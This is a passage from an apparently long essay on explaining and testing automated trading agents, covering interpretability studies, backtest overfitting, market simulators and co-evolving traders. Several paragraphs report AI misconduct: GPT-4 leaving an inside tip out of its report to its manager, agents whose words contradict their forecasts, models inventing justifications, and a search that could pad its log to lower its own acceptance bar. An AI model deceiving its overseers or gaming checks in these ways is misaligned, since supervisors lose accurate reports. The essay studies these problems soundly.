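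No published study seems to have taken a trained order-book trader, varied the conditions in its simulator one by one, and checked the resulting explanation against new behaviour. The closest is *Combining Deep Learning on Order Books with Reinforcement Learning for Profitable Trading* (2023), which varied the inputs to its three agents directly, without rerunning the market. The agents use price forecasts for several horizons to decide when to switch between betting on a rise and betting on a fall. The study fed them nearly the full range of forecasts from the training data and charted how much each agent expected to gain by switching.

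The charts mostly look as one would hope. A forecast of a rise makes it worthwhile to switch to betting on a rise. When the forecast is near zero, all three agents predict a loss from switching, because every switch costs money. A less predictable result is that the DQN agent, a neural network, relied mainly on the first forecast horizon to bet on a rise and on the third to bet on a fall. There is no obvious market reason for this difference, so a firm might want to investigate it before letting the agent trade. Because the charts average over all the instruments, they are a poor guide to what an agent will do with any one of them.

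*LiveTradeBench* (2025) applied language-model traders' decisions several days late to test whether the decisions were merely guesses. Performance got systematically worse, so the decisions must have depended on current information, but the test can't identify which information.

Withholding a learned trader's inputs one at a time can show which of them affect its decisions. *Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?* (2026) did this with a language model that imitates real investors' decisions. Recent trading history had the largest effect on whether the model predicted a trade. The study did not add the inputs' separate effects together because the inputs overlapped, as changes in a portfolio partly reveal recent trades. It also warned that an input may change the model's prediction without having caused the investor's behaviour. The same warning applies to a decision tree that imitates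 a trader, since experiments on the tree show what affects the tree's decisions, which may differ from what affects the trader's.

### Looking inside the network

The methods so far use only the network's inputs and outputs. Interpretability researchers also study the numbers inside a network, usually a language model. A typical example from finance, *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), followed GPT-2, a small and old language model, as it completed a sentence about the share price of a company with good earnings. "Fall" scored higher than "rise" in the early layers and lower in the later ones. The paper describes such methods as not yet widely known or used in real financial systems. No study of this kind seems to exist for a reinforcement-learning policy that places orders. The closest work is on models that forecast returns or classify news.

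The main tool is the sparse autoencoder. Each layer of a network passes on a long list of numbers, and a concept such as inflation is spread across many of them. The autoencoder is a second network that turns this list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. It learns to reconstruct the original list from the longer one. Ideally, each entry in the longer list, called a feature, corresponds to one concept, and people label it by looking at which inputs make it nonzero.

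Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, show how badly explaining a network can go wrong. They studied a network that forecasts five-day returns for 50 large American companies, using data from 2004 to 2025. In an earlier version of the work, the network's internal features identified rising, falling and sideways markets with a perfect score of 1.00, and the result held up in separate tests on the 2008 crisis and the Covid crash. This seemed to show that the network had learned its own representation of a bear market.

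The team then found that the labels "rising", "falling" and "sideways" came from variables that were also inputs to the network. Part of the network's training had also rewarded it for predicting the labels. Once they removed both problems, the score fell to 0.398. A simple statistical model using the raw inputs scored 0.435, and features from an untrained network with random weights scored 0.364. The crisis tests had not caught the problems because both were present in every period.

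Roy and colleagues withdrew all five of their original findings. A few features did follow an outside index of financial stress, with correlations of up to 0.79. But the network had no skill at forecasting returns on new data, so even a correct explanation would have been of little use to a trader. Their comparison with an untrained network takes little compute and would be a sensible minimum for anyone who reports finding a concept inside a trading model.

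Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, used an existing autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small language model, and found that 7,278 of its 131,072 features concerned 46 economic topics. They gave the model newspaper articles and had it predict whether each of 14 economic quantities would rise or fall. They then multiplied each feature's activity by the effect that a small change in that activity would have on the prediction. For an article about a bank that had lost a client and was cutting jobs, for example, features for passive investing were prominent when the question was about the stock market, and features for human resources were prominent when it was about employment.

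The team also changed features in the model to see how its output changed. During the 2008 financial crisis, the model predicted that the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills would rise, while professional forecasters expected a fall. Its explanation was that frightened investors would buy safe Treasury bills, but that buying would push the rate down, contradicting the prediction. When the team boosted a feature associated with central banks' bond purchases, the model predicted a fall, and its output referred to the central bank's response.

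The comparison with professional forecasters revealed this fault, and the autoencoder only helped to repair it. It is unclear whether the repair shows what caused the fault, because boosting a feature linked to central banks' efforts to lower rates would probably push the forecast down whatever the cause.

Another experiment gave better evidence for the method. The model had to choose between two equally risky projects, worth $12 million and $7 million, so its attitude to risk shouldn't have mattered. But as prompts told it to be more and more risk-averse, it eventually chose the $7 million project. This may be because the prompts also reduced the activity of features related to capital budgeting, the standard way of comparing projects. When the team increased a risk-aversion feature directly, the model kept choosing the $12 million project. The result is relevant to firms that adjust a trader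 by rewriting its prompt.

Chen and colleagues also built a trading strategy from the model's classifications of more than two million news alerts. Reducing a feature for positive sentiment made the model classify fewer alerts as good news, and the strategy's Sharpe ratio rose from 4.24 to 4.51. Telling the model to be less optimistic lowered the ratio to well below 4.24. These experiments at least let someone change the model's behaviour in an intended direction, which most attribution studies do not attempt.

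### Asking for the reasons

Reading what a language-model trader writes is much less work. *TradingAgents* (2024) describes a system in which several language models debate each trade, and claims "high explainability" because the system's decisions come in ordinary language. The written reasons explain a trade only if they are faithful, meaning that the model acted on them.

A reader can catch some faults in a model's written analysis, such as a wrong ratio, whether or not that analysis led to the trade. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026), models wrote persuasive analyses that contained inconsistent data, misread figures and arithmetic mistakes. But faultless text may still accompany bad trades. *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026) found that long debates between models could lower returns even when their reasoning got the top score for quality, because the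 models drifted into agreeing with each other.

Tests of faithfulness check whether a model's stated reasoning predicts its answer when the question changes. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a second model uses the first model's reasoning to predict the first model's answer to a slightly different question. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with themselves, builds the changed question from whatever the model's explanation gives as the decisive factor. If a trader's explanation is that it sold because of a bad earnings report and would otherwise have held, the test replaces the report with a good one and checks whether the trader holds. Most of the other methods have yet to meet this standard of prediction.

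Deleting a report from a trading model's input doesn't reliably show whether the model used it. The share price may have fallen when the report came out, so the price history may still contain much of the same information. A model that keeps selling without the report may still have used it when it was there.

Chen and colleagues asked Gemma to weight the 46 topics by their importance to each forecast, then compared these weights with the contributions they had measured from features inside the model. The match was statistically significant for ten of the 14 quantities, but not for the other four, which included the Treasury bill rate. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model's explanations are an unreliable guide to its reasoning. That is probably right, but a mismatch shows only that at least one of the two accounts is wrong, and the internal one is also an approximation. The two accounts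 came from different prompts as well, and the model answered one with a single letter and the other with a list of weighted topics.

A larger study, *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026), finds that stated intentions carry some information about trades. It simulated markets with agents based on 14 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. Before trading, each agent updated separate files of plans and insights. The study counted words about buying and selling in these files and compared them with 68,739 later decisions. When the plans leaned towards buying, the agent was about 20 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer than when the plans were neutral. For the insights, the difference was about 17 points.

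So a reader of the plans could predict the direction of trading better than someone who hadn't read them, though far from perfectly. Ouyang and Sui also call the text a "causal driver" of the trades. The regression can't show that, because the same model produced the plans and the orders from much the same information. Rewriting an agent's plans just before it places its order could test the claim. Ouyang and Sui did show that telling every agent to ignore price trends made bubbles smaller, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that such a prompt may change much else.

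In other experiments, agents' language did not match their numerical outputs, so it would have misled a supervisor who relied on it. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025), agents based on GPT-3.5 kept writing optimistically about a market even as their price forecasts began to fall. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) gave trading agents placebo feedback about risk, which could make them sound more aware of risk. False audit reports could make them too cautious.

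The best-known case is an insider-trading experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 played an investment manager in a simulation. It received an inside tip, made the trade, and then left the tip out of its report to its manager. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that this doesn't establish an intention to deceive, since the model may have been continuing the story in its prompt, and instructions that discouraged the trade made it much less likely. A compliance officer doesn't need to settle whether the model intended to deceive, but would have needed the record of its inputs to find the omitted tip. Xia and colleagues similarly say in their review that faithful explanations require structured decision logs.

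Training can make the problem worse. According to *Trade-R1* (2026), models that learn from market rewards tend to become trend followers that invent justifications for their trades. The paper proposes checking the evidence, reasoning and decision against each other and rewarding the model when they match. This should reduce invented facts, but a model could still learn to write a well-supported argument for a trade it would have made anyway.

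Sometimes there may be little reasoning to read. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) gave language models risky choices and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a mathematical one. More than half of the reasoning models chose much the same way each time, but some changed their choices significantly when asked for a mathematical explanation, and conversational models often chose less rationally when asked for one. If a firm asks for explanations during an audit and turns them off to save time in live trading, the audited trader and the live one may make different trades.

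## Why tests do not settle how a trader will behave

A firm might decide it doesn't need to explain its trader. People took aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, and its good record was reason enough. Similarly, the firm could test its trader thoroughly and rely on the results.

Aspirin's record is a better guide to its future effects than a trader's test record is to its future behaviour. Unlike aspirin, a trader may have been picked as the best of a thousand candidates after a single test, so its score may be due to luck. The market it trades in may also differ from the test market, whereas headaches in 1950 were much like headaches in 1900. Once the trader places real orders, other traders will also respond to them.

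### How good luck can look

Suppose a search tries $N$ strategies on the same data, and none of them has any merit. It scores each by its Sharpe ratio, here counting only the return above that of a safe investment and expressed per year. The true ratio is zero for all of them, but over one year luck scatters the measured ratios around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. The search reports the highest. With $y$ years of data, according to Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, the expected value of that highest ratio is about

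$$\frac{0.423\,z(1-1/N)+0.577\,z(1-0.368/N)}{\sqrt{y}}.$$

Here $z(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$. For 1,000 strategies the two values of $z$ are 3.09 and 3.38, and their weighted average is about 3.3.

| Worthless strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio, one year of data | Best Sharpe ratio, five years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 45 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
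| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.2 |

The first few tries inflate the best ratio the most. Ten tries are enough to produce a ratio that would please many investors, while going from a thousand to a million adds only 1.6. More data reduces the inflation slowly, and it takes more than ten years of data to bring the best ratio from 1,000 tries down to 1.

The formula assumes that the strategies are independent, but the candidates in a real search resemble one another. The language-model searches for bitcoin programs tried about a thousand candidates on a single year's prices. All of them descended from one program that already made money, so there was less scope for luck than the table suggests. Even so, nobody could tell from the 2024 scores alone how much of the improvement was real.

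*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests with later results for 888 algorithms written by users of Quantopian, a company that let people write and test trading algorithms online. Each algorithm had at least six months of later results. The backtest Sharpe ratio, the number people usually quote, explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The more backtests a user had run on an algorithm, the further its later results fell short of the backtest. Other features of the backtest, such as volatility and the worst fall from a peak, predicted later performance better, and a machine-learning model that combined many such features explained 17% of the variation.

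People wrote those algorithms, so the problem isn't unique to automated design, though an optimiser tries many more candidates. The damage also depends on how good the strategies are. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) finds that strategies with a low true Sharpe ratio are the most prone to overfitting.

### Correcting for the search

One remedy is to raise the bar as the search gets longer. The deflated Sharpe ratio, from Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, compares a strategy with the best result that luck would be expected to produce:

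$$\text{DSR}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{S-B}{E}\right),\qquad E^2=\frac{1-m_3S+(m_4-1)S^2/4}{T-1}.$$

$S$ is the strategy's Sharpe ratio per day. $B$, the bar, is the top line of the earlier formula multiplied by the standard deviation of the candidates' ratios. $E$ is the typical error in $S$ after $T$ days, adjusted for lopsided returns ($m_3$) and extreme days ($m_4$). $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

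A strategy with normally distributed returns and an annual ratio of 4.0 over 250 trading days has a daily ratio of 0.253. If it was the only strategy tried, the bar is zero and the result is above 0.999. If it was the best of 1,000 independent candidates, the bar is about 0.206 per day and the result falls to 0.77, below the usual standard of 0.95. It would then need an annual ratio of about 4.9 to pass.

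*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, a second paper by Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), tests the selection process instead. The method divides every candidate's record into, say, 16 blocks of time. It picks eight blocks, finds the candidate that did best in them, and checks how that candidate ranks in the other eight. There are 12,870 ways to pick the eight blocks. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these selections in which the best candidate ranks below the median in the remaining blocks.

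In one of the paper's examples, the winning strategies had Sharpe ratios between 1 and 3 in the half of the data used to select them, but about 78% of them lost money in the other half. The probability of overfitting was 74%, compared with about 4% for a real investment strategy. A low probability of overfitting doesn't guarantee a profit, because the best of a set of bad strategies can rank first in both halves and still lose money.

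The simplest remedy is to keep some data back and test only the best-performing strategy on it. Bailey and colleagues criticise this practice sharply. Researchers already know roughly how markets behaved in the reserved period, and that knowledge can influence their designs. (A language model may have read about the period in training.) If the reserved period is short, a good strategy can also fail or a bad one pass by chance. And if a team looks at the result, changes its method and tests again, the reserved data has become part of the search.

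Testing a strategy on data that did not exist when it was designed avoids most of these problems. The researchers Leinweber and Sisk announced a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results six months later. But the test has to run for long enough. Below Quantopian's announcement of the study, the winner of its first contest explained that he had chosen his shares by searching the web for lists of the best performers during the backtest period. His algorithm performed very well in the contest's month of new data and then failed.

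### What the corrections cannot correct

The first two corrections require a complete count of everything the search tried. This is easier with automated design because a program can log every candidate, while a person can't remember every idea they tried over a year. *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gençay, 2026) describes a language-model search that keeps such a log. The search ran on 453 American shares and on 39 exchange-traded funds, and the tests rejected every strategy it found.

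Even with a full log, somebody must decide what counts as a separate try. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) counted all 545 experiments in its log, although most were not trading strategies, and had only 139 days of test data, so its bar came to 0.26 per day, or more than 4 per year. Counting near-copies once lowers the bar. A follow-up study, *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026), found that a hundred candidates amounted to six to eight independent ones. By the formula for one year of data, the best of a hundred worthless strategies would reach about 2.5, and the best of seven about 1.4.

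Neither correction detects when a test gives a strategy future information. Gençay deliberately included a strategy that could see future prices, and it passed both corrections with a Sharpe ratio of 35. The corrections are designed to detect scores that could be due to luck, and this score came from knowing future prices. His search prevents the problem by letting the model build strategies only from a list of approved inputs, none of which contains future information.

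The follow-up study applied the correction during the search, so a candidate had to meet a threshold before it could be selected. Of the 37 searches with this threshold, 36 ended without selecting a strategy, while all 16 searches without it selected one. The selected strategies' later returns were not clearly different from zero in any of the set-ups.

But if the bar is part of the search, the search can learn to lower it. The bar rises with the number of candidates tried and with the spread of their scores. After 100 candidates, adding one with an exactly average score reduces the spread by about 0.5% but raises the allowance for the number of tries by only about 0.1%, so the bar drops. A search could therefore get a candidate accepted by padding the log with mediocre near-copies. Gençay reproduced the effect in a controlled test and proposes either setting a minimum for the spread or using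 a bar that can only rise.

Strict tests also reject good strategies. A Sharpe ratio measured over $y$ years is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{y}$ through luck. Gençay's reserved periods were four and nine years long, so the typical errors were 0.5 and 0.33. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 would be worth having but would usually fail a strict test. He calculates that certifying a moderately good strategy that trades slowly takes either decades of data or many separate bets, and few strategies or markets stay the same for decades.

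### The best trader, but in which market?

Overfitting to data is at least a familiar danger. A trader can also suit the design of the test, and then fresh data from the same kind of test won't reveal the problem. (Cliff worried about this with ZIP60, which the search had fitted to its own test markets.)

The clearest case is Adaptive-Aggressive (AA), the algorithm that topped the rankings in 2011. Several teams had confirmed its lead, but mostly in experiments that followed the pattern Vernon Smith set in 1962, with an equilibrium price that stayed fixed apart from an occasional jump. Cliff (2019), in *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets*, ran more than 3.4 million simulated sessions to test whether AA would still lead under different market conditions.

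AA's rivals were ZIP, the random traders of Gode and Sunder, and a very simple program called Shaver, or SHVR. SHVR looks at the best price in the order book and improves on it by a penny, provided that it wouldn't trade at a loss. With the book as it stood at 10:04, a buyer running SHVR would bid £9.99. It learns nothing and makes no forecasts. Cliff tried every possible mixture of the four programs in markets of different sizes, with a hundred sessions for each mixture, and compared average profit per trader:

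| Equilibrium price | Competitors | Sessions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, or with sudden jumps | AA and ZIP only | 7,800 | AA earned more when it was in the majority |
| Fixed, or with sudden jumps | All four | 546,000 | No difference that mattered |
| Followed real prices | All four | 1,716,000 | AA came third, well behind SHVR and ZIP |

AA had earned its reputation in tests like the one in the first row. In the second, even the random traders did as well as AA. The third used the price movements of six real assets over a day, including IBM shares, copper and the pound, and the traders ranked in the same order for all six.

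Cliff attributes the reversal to AA's design. AA estimates volatility from how far recent prices lie from its estimate of the equilibrium price, and it ignores any trend in the equilibrium. That is harmless if the equilibrium hardly ever moves. He calls the wider problem "methodological over-fitting", because researchers had for years repeated the same style of experiment and developed traders that suited it. Replications didn't expose this because they used the same kind of market.

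In the new test, every buyer had the same price limit, every seller had a limit ten cents lower, and each asset contributed only one day of prices. Cliff had invented one of the winners and also had to adapt AA to work with an order book, so he kept his changes to AA small. The study is therefore much better evidence that AA's lead depended on the test than that SHVR is a good trader.

Changing only the competitors can change the winner. A 2015 master's thesis by Vach, which prompted Cliff's study, set AA against ZIP and GDX, a successor to IBM's MGD. AA won in some mixtures and GDX in others. Cliff's simulator normally lets every trader act once per step in random order, however long its calculations take. In *Fools Rush In*, Hanifan and Cartlidge (2020) changed this by measuring how long each program takes to compute and giving the faster ones a corresponding advantage. SHVR then beat AA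 even with a fixed equilibrium price, the setting in which AA had looked strongest. Speed alone didn't determine the results, since some faster programs did worse against certain opponents.

An explanation of AA would have been useful here. Someone who knew how it estimates volatility could have suspected that it would struggle with a drifting price, and could have tested that first. Nothing in its record of wins suggested this weakness. However, Cliff offered his explanation after seeing the results, and he didn't check it by fixing that part of AA and rerunning the sessions.

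### Past prices do not react

A backtest on recorded data can show what the 600-share order in the earlier example would have cost, but not what would have happened next, because the recording contains only the orders that people sent on a day when nobody bought those 600 shares. If the order had been real, some sellers might have noticed the purchase and raised their prices, or others might have replaced the offers it had used up.

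Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, name the absence of other traders' reactions as a key weakness of replaying past data. The practice is still common. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026), for example, replays recorded order books and acknowledges that these reactions are missing. The omission may hardly matter for a trader that buys a few shares at a time, but when a trader sells a million, those reactions are much of what the firm needs to predict.

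Markets also change for reasons unrelated to the trader. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) compared backtests with live results for 1,726 rule-based strategies that ten financial institutions had sold to large investors. After launch, annual returns, adjusted to the same level of risk, fell by 2.1 to 3.1 percentage points. When Liu compared each strategy with others of the same type, such as those that follow trends, backtests barely predicted live returns, so the good backtests had mostly reflected good times for that type of strategy. Strategies launched after an unusually strong run deteriorated most.

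The true gap is probably wider, since the figures leave out trading costs and include only strategies the institutions thought good enough to launch. Overfitting and changed conditions are hard to separate in such data. An investor loses the same money either way, but correcting for the number of tries addresses only overfitting.

### A trader that has changed since its test

Adaptive traders pose a further problem because the firm tests them in one state and runs them in another. Two copies of the ZIP seller that was asking 120 can respond differently to the same bid, even though their code and settings are identical. One copy is fresh from the test. The other has been trading and has lowered its price to 113.43 after three deals in the market at 110. If a buyer bids 115, the first copy refuses and the second accepts.

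A test shows how a design $\theta$ behaves in the states $s$ that arose during the test, but live trading may produce other states. A ZIP seller's state is little more than a margin and the size of its last step, so a firm could test a wide range of values. But if a trader keeps adjusting thousands of network weights, nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of its possible states.

A firm can switch off the learning after the test, or restore the tested state every morning. Either step makes the test record more relevant, but the firm loses some or all of the adaptation it wanted. Otherwise it has to test how the trader learns, by running it through many different histories. These should include the market's reactions to the trader's own orders, which recorded data can't supply. If the firm instead repeats the whole search each night, it starts every day with a design that has no live record.

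### Simulators that respond

A better simulator could fill some of these gaps. Balch and colleagues describe the alternative to replay as a market of simulated traders, who watch prices and so respond to a new trader's orders. But nobody knows how realistic those responses are.

Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, fitted a simulator to two years of data on four American shares priced at around $30. It generates each new order at random, with probabilities that depend on the spread and on the balance between the best bid and the best offer. They started from the queue-reactive model, an older type of simulator that Espana and colleagues used to train their execution agent. In that model, a large order moves the price while it is being carried out but has no after-effect. They warn that a simulator that ignores its user's effect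 on the market makes profits look too high and risks too low. Their version adds a memory of recent trades, so the price rises during a large purchase and partly falls back afterwards. It also includes races, in which several traders react to the same event almost at once. In their trials, whether a strategy made money depended heavily on details of how it placed its orders.

They built the reaction to large orders into the simulator. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, asked whether neural networks can pick it up from data. They tested five networks that had learned to predict the next message in an order book, much as a language model predicts the next word. Into the networks' simulated markets they fed large orders in 100 pieces, and measured how far the price moved. In real markets the movement follows roughly

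$$I=\sigma\,Y\left(\frac{Q}{V}\right)^{\beta},\qquad \beta\approx 0.5,$$

where $Q$ is the size of the order, $V$ the day's volume, $\sigma$ the day's volatility and $Y$ a constant. An order four times as large therefore moves the price about twice as far.

The team ran each test a second time with the injected orders hidden from the network, to separate its learned reaction from the mechanical effect of using up offers, and found that the networks did react. The exponent relating order size to price movement was between 0.63 and 1.21, depending on the network and the share, so an order four times as large moves the price between 2.4 and 5.4 times as far. After a large order ends in a real market, a third to a half of the price movement reverses. In the networks' markets none of it did, so pausing to let the price recover would not benefit an execution agent trained there.

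The study also shows why realistic data is weak evidence that a simulated market is realistic. A replay of real messages passes the benchmark's first check perfectly but doesn't react to anything. Much of the older evidence for simulators is that their data looks realistic. Van Oort and colleagues, for instance, found that a detailed model of the American stock market reproduced known patterns in real prices more accurately when it included a trader that learns. They added only one because, if every trader learns, the best strategy keeps changing.

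### Starting small

The remaining option is to test in the real market. A firm can first run the trader on live prices without sending orders, then give it a little money, and raise its limits if all goes well. Once it is trading, other traders' reactions, delays and fees are all real.

If a trader sends thousands of orders a day, a trial like this will show within a week how often they fill and what they cost. Profit takes far longer to judge, because over three months luck alone moves an annual Sharpe ratio by about 2. Choosing the best of several traders this way also brings back the selection problem, this time with real money. If a firm tries 20 worthless traders for three months and promotes the best, the formula for the luckiest of $N$ gives an expected ratio of about 3.8.

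Testing with small orders also reveals little about large ones, unless the firm is willing to extrapolate from a rule such as the square-root law. And a short trial will probably miss rare conditions. If a dangerous kind of market occurs once every three years on average, a three-month trial has about an 8% chance of including one.

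## Markets of traders that adapt to each other

A trial with real money shows how other traders respond to a new trader during the trial. They may respond differently a month later, because some will have adapted to it while it was adapting to them. This mutual adaptation is called co-evolution, and even someone who understood every trader in the market might not be able to predict where it would lead.

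Testing this requires a market of traders simple enough to understand completely. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Cliff, 2022) introduced such a trader, called PRZI (pronounced "pressie"). It is based on Gode and Sunder's random traders, and one number between −1 and +1 sets its whole strategy.

### A strategy that is one number

The number sets how urgently the trader wants a deal. Take the order book at 10:04, with a best bid of £9.98 and a best offer of £10.02, and a buyer who may pay up to £10.05:

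| Urgency | What the buyer bids | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | £10.05, its limit | It buys at once for £10.02 and saves 3p |
| 0 | Any price from 1p to £10.05, all equally likely | It nearly always bids too low to trade at once |
| −1 | £9.99, a penny above the best bid | It waits, and saves 6p if a seller accepts |

At −1, the trader is the same as SHVR, the program that beat AA in Cliff's earlier tests. At values in between, it still bids at random but favours one end of the price range. At +0.5, for example, it picks prices near its limit more often than low ones.

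Each trader tunes its own urgency by hill-climbing. It trades with each of a few candidate values for a set time and keeps the one that earns the most profit per second. It then replaces the others with copies of that value, typically altered by about 0.01, and starts again. A person wrote this procedure, and anyone can tell what the trader is doing by reading its urgency value.

### Whether the strategies settle

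Cliff began with a single adaptive seller among 59 traders that always quoted their limits. The most profitable urgency for this seller was about 0.8. Its actual urgency started at 0, climbed for eight or nine simulated days of round-the-clock trading, and then stayed near 0.85. In five runs it finished between 0.86 and 0.93. Anyone who had measured the profit at each urgency could have roughly predicted the seller's final urgency.

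Alexandrov, Cliff and Figuero (2021), in *Exploring Coevolutionary Dynamics of Competitive Arms-Races*, let one buyer and one seller adapt while every other trader's strategy stayed fixed. Each of the two strategies was a single number, so they could plot the pair as a point on a plane and draw an arrow showing where it would move next. The arrows led to a single point, with the buyer at about −0.75 and the seller at about +0.75. The pair drifted at random only near the middle of the plane, and once it left that area it moved towards the same point.

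A map of a market with 50 adapting traders needs 50 dimensions, so nobody can draw it. Alexandrov and colleagues tried recurrence plots, which mark each time the whole market comes back close to an earlier state. The plots had visible structure, but they didn't show what the market was doing or where it was going. The researchers describe this as an unsolved problem and ask others to work on it.

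Cliff's later study ran 30 buyers and 30 sellers, all adapting, for much longer:

| Length and number of runs | Starting urgencies | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, several runs | All 0 | The traders settled around 0.7 after about 12 days |
| 30 days | Random | The buyers formed four clusters by day 13, which began to break up around day 22 |
| 300 days, eight runs | Random | Some populations settled, but in others buyers were still changing cluster after day 200 |
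| 1,500 days, six runs | Random | Five populations returned to an earlier state, one of them after more than 1,000 days |

There was no news in these markets, and the traders' price limits never changed. In the second row, the clusters held for nine days and then dissolved without any outside cause. Each trader made about 150,000 deals in those nine days. Cliff found no pattern in when buyers changed cluster or which way they went. A test lasting a few months would also have been too short to show the 1,000-day cycle, which took around a billion deals to complete.

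Interaction may not explain all of this. The lone seller settled neatly, but it started at 0, and the sixty traders that all started at 0 settled neatly too. A fair comparison would need lone traders with random starting points. Some of those might well stay at the patient end of the scale, where Cliff found a second, smaller peak in profit.

An observer of these markets could forecast the sellers' behaviour and the total profit, but not what a particular buyer would be doing months later. In all eight of the 300-day runs, most sellers quickly moved to about +0.9, a few went to about −1, and both groups stayed there. The total profit of the sixty traders also stopped changing within about 50 days, so whatever the buyers gained after that, the sellers lost. The total differed between runs, and the share of patient traders accounted for about 70% of the difference.

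It is easier to explain the break-up of a cluster after it happens. As with ZIP, a replay of the run would show the moment when buyer 12 earned slightly more at 0.31 than at 0.30. Thousands of such facts would fully explain the break-up, but they wouldn't help predict the next one.

The way traders search for strategies also affects the market. In *Metapopulation Differential Co-Evolution of Trading Strategies in a Model Financial Market*, Cliff replaced the hill-climber with differential evolution, which makes new candidates from the differences between existing ones, and the traders' total profit rose greatly. In *Differential Weight and Population Size of PRDE Traders*, Herbert changed only two settings of this optimiser, the number of candidates each trader keeps and the size of the jumps between them. The best combination produced 22% more total profit than the worst. Large jumps send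 traders to the ends of the urgency scale, so more of them become very urgent, and urgent traders make more deals. Someone who knew every trader's current urgency but not these two settings would soon mispredict the market.

PRZI traders can never become another kind of trader. To remove that limit, Alexandrov and colleagues used genetic programming to evolve the strategies of 50 buyers, which started as copies of SHVR and could in principle grow into any program. Profits rose for a few generations and then steadily fell because of ordinary competition. A trader that improves on the best price by 2p loses the deal to one that improves on it by 3p, which loses to one that improves on it by 4p, until nobody makes much. By generation 30 the best program was a long chain of subtractions that took 34 off the best price. This was only one run, but its result was easier to explain than the behaviour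 of the sixty one-number traders, because competition pushed every program in the same direction.

A market can be hard to predict even if its traders don't learn. Steinbacher, Steinbacher and Steinbacher (2025), in *Bimodal Dynamics of the Artificial Limit Order Book Stock Exchange*, simulated short-sighted traders with simple rules. From identical starting conditions, the price either stayed above zero indefinitely or collapsed to zero. They attribute the two outcomes to the trading rules, not to randomness. Something must have differed between the runs, such as the order in which traders acted, because a program with the same inputs gives the same result. Presumably the rules make both outcomes possible, and small differences between runs determine which one occurs.

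### Feedback, similarity and speed

Three mechanisms can make a market of well-understood traders unstable. One is feedback. Suppose that every penny the price falls causes some traders to sell, and that their sales push the price down by a further $g$ pence. An initial fall of one penny then grows to

$$1+g+g^2+g^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-g}\quad\text{pence, if } g<1.$$

The total fall is 2p if $g$ is 0.5, 10p if $g$ is 0.9, and 20p if $g$ is 0.95. If $g$ is 1 or more, the fall continues until new buyers arrive or the exchange stops trading. The programs that some observers blamed for the crash of 1987 could have behaved like this.

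The sum also shows why understanding the traders may not be enough to predict the market. The value of $g$ depends on how many shares each trader holds and how much money is waiting to buy, and firms keep both figures private. When $g$ is close to 1, a small error in estimating it causes a large error in the predicted fall. An analyst who estimates $g$ at 0.90 when it is 0.95 will predict half the actual fall.

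Another mechanism is similarity. Imagine 100 traders who each buy or sell 100 shares, with either equally likely. If they decide independently, most of their orders cancel out. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two traders' decisions, the typical imbalance between buying and selling is

$$100\sqrt{n+n(n-1)\rho}\quad\text{shares, with } n=100.$$

This imbalance is 1,000 shares when $\rho$ is 0, about 3,300 when it is 0.1, and 10,000 when all the traders do the same thing. A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice from the orders of any two traders, but it more than triples the imbalance the rest of the market has to absorb.

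The selling happens too fast for a person to intervene. A person needs about a second to notice a signal and react. If each round of feedback takes the selling programs a tenth of a second, ten rounds will pass in that time. With $g$ at 0.9, the price will already have fallen by nearly 7p of the eventual 10p.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report nearly five months later. They traced the fall to a large sale in a market where investors were already worried about European debt.

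A fund company was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on an index of American shares. It used an execution program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, which are programs that buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long, bought some of the contracts and then began selling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, while their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The extra trading raised the volume, so the fund company's program sold faster. Other buyers withdrew and the price fell sharply, until an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, after which the price began to recover.

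(In 2015 US authorities also charged a trader in London, alleging that his deceptive orders had contributed to the crash.)

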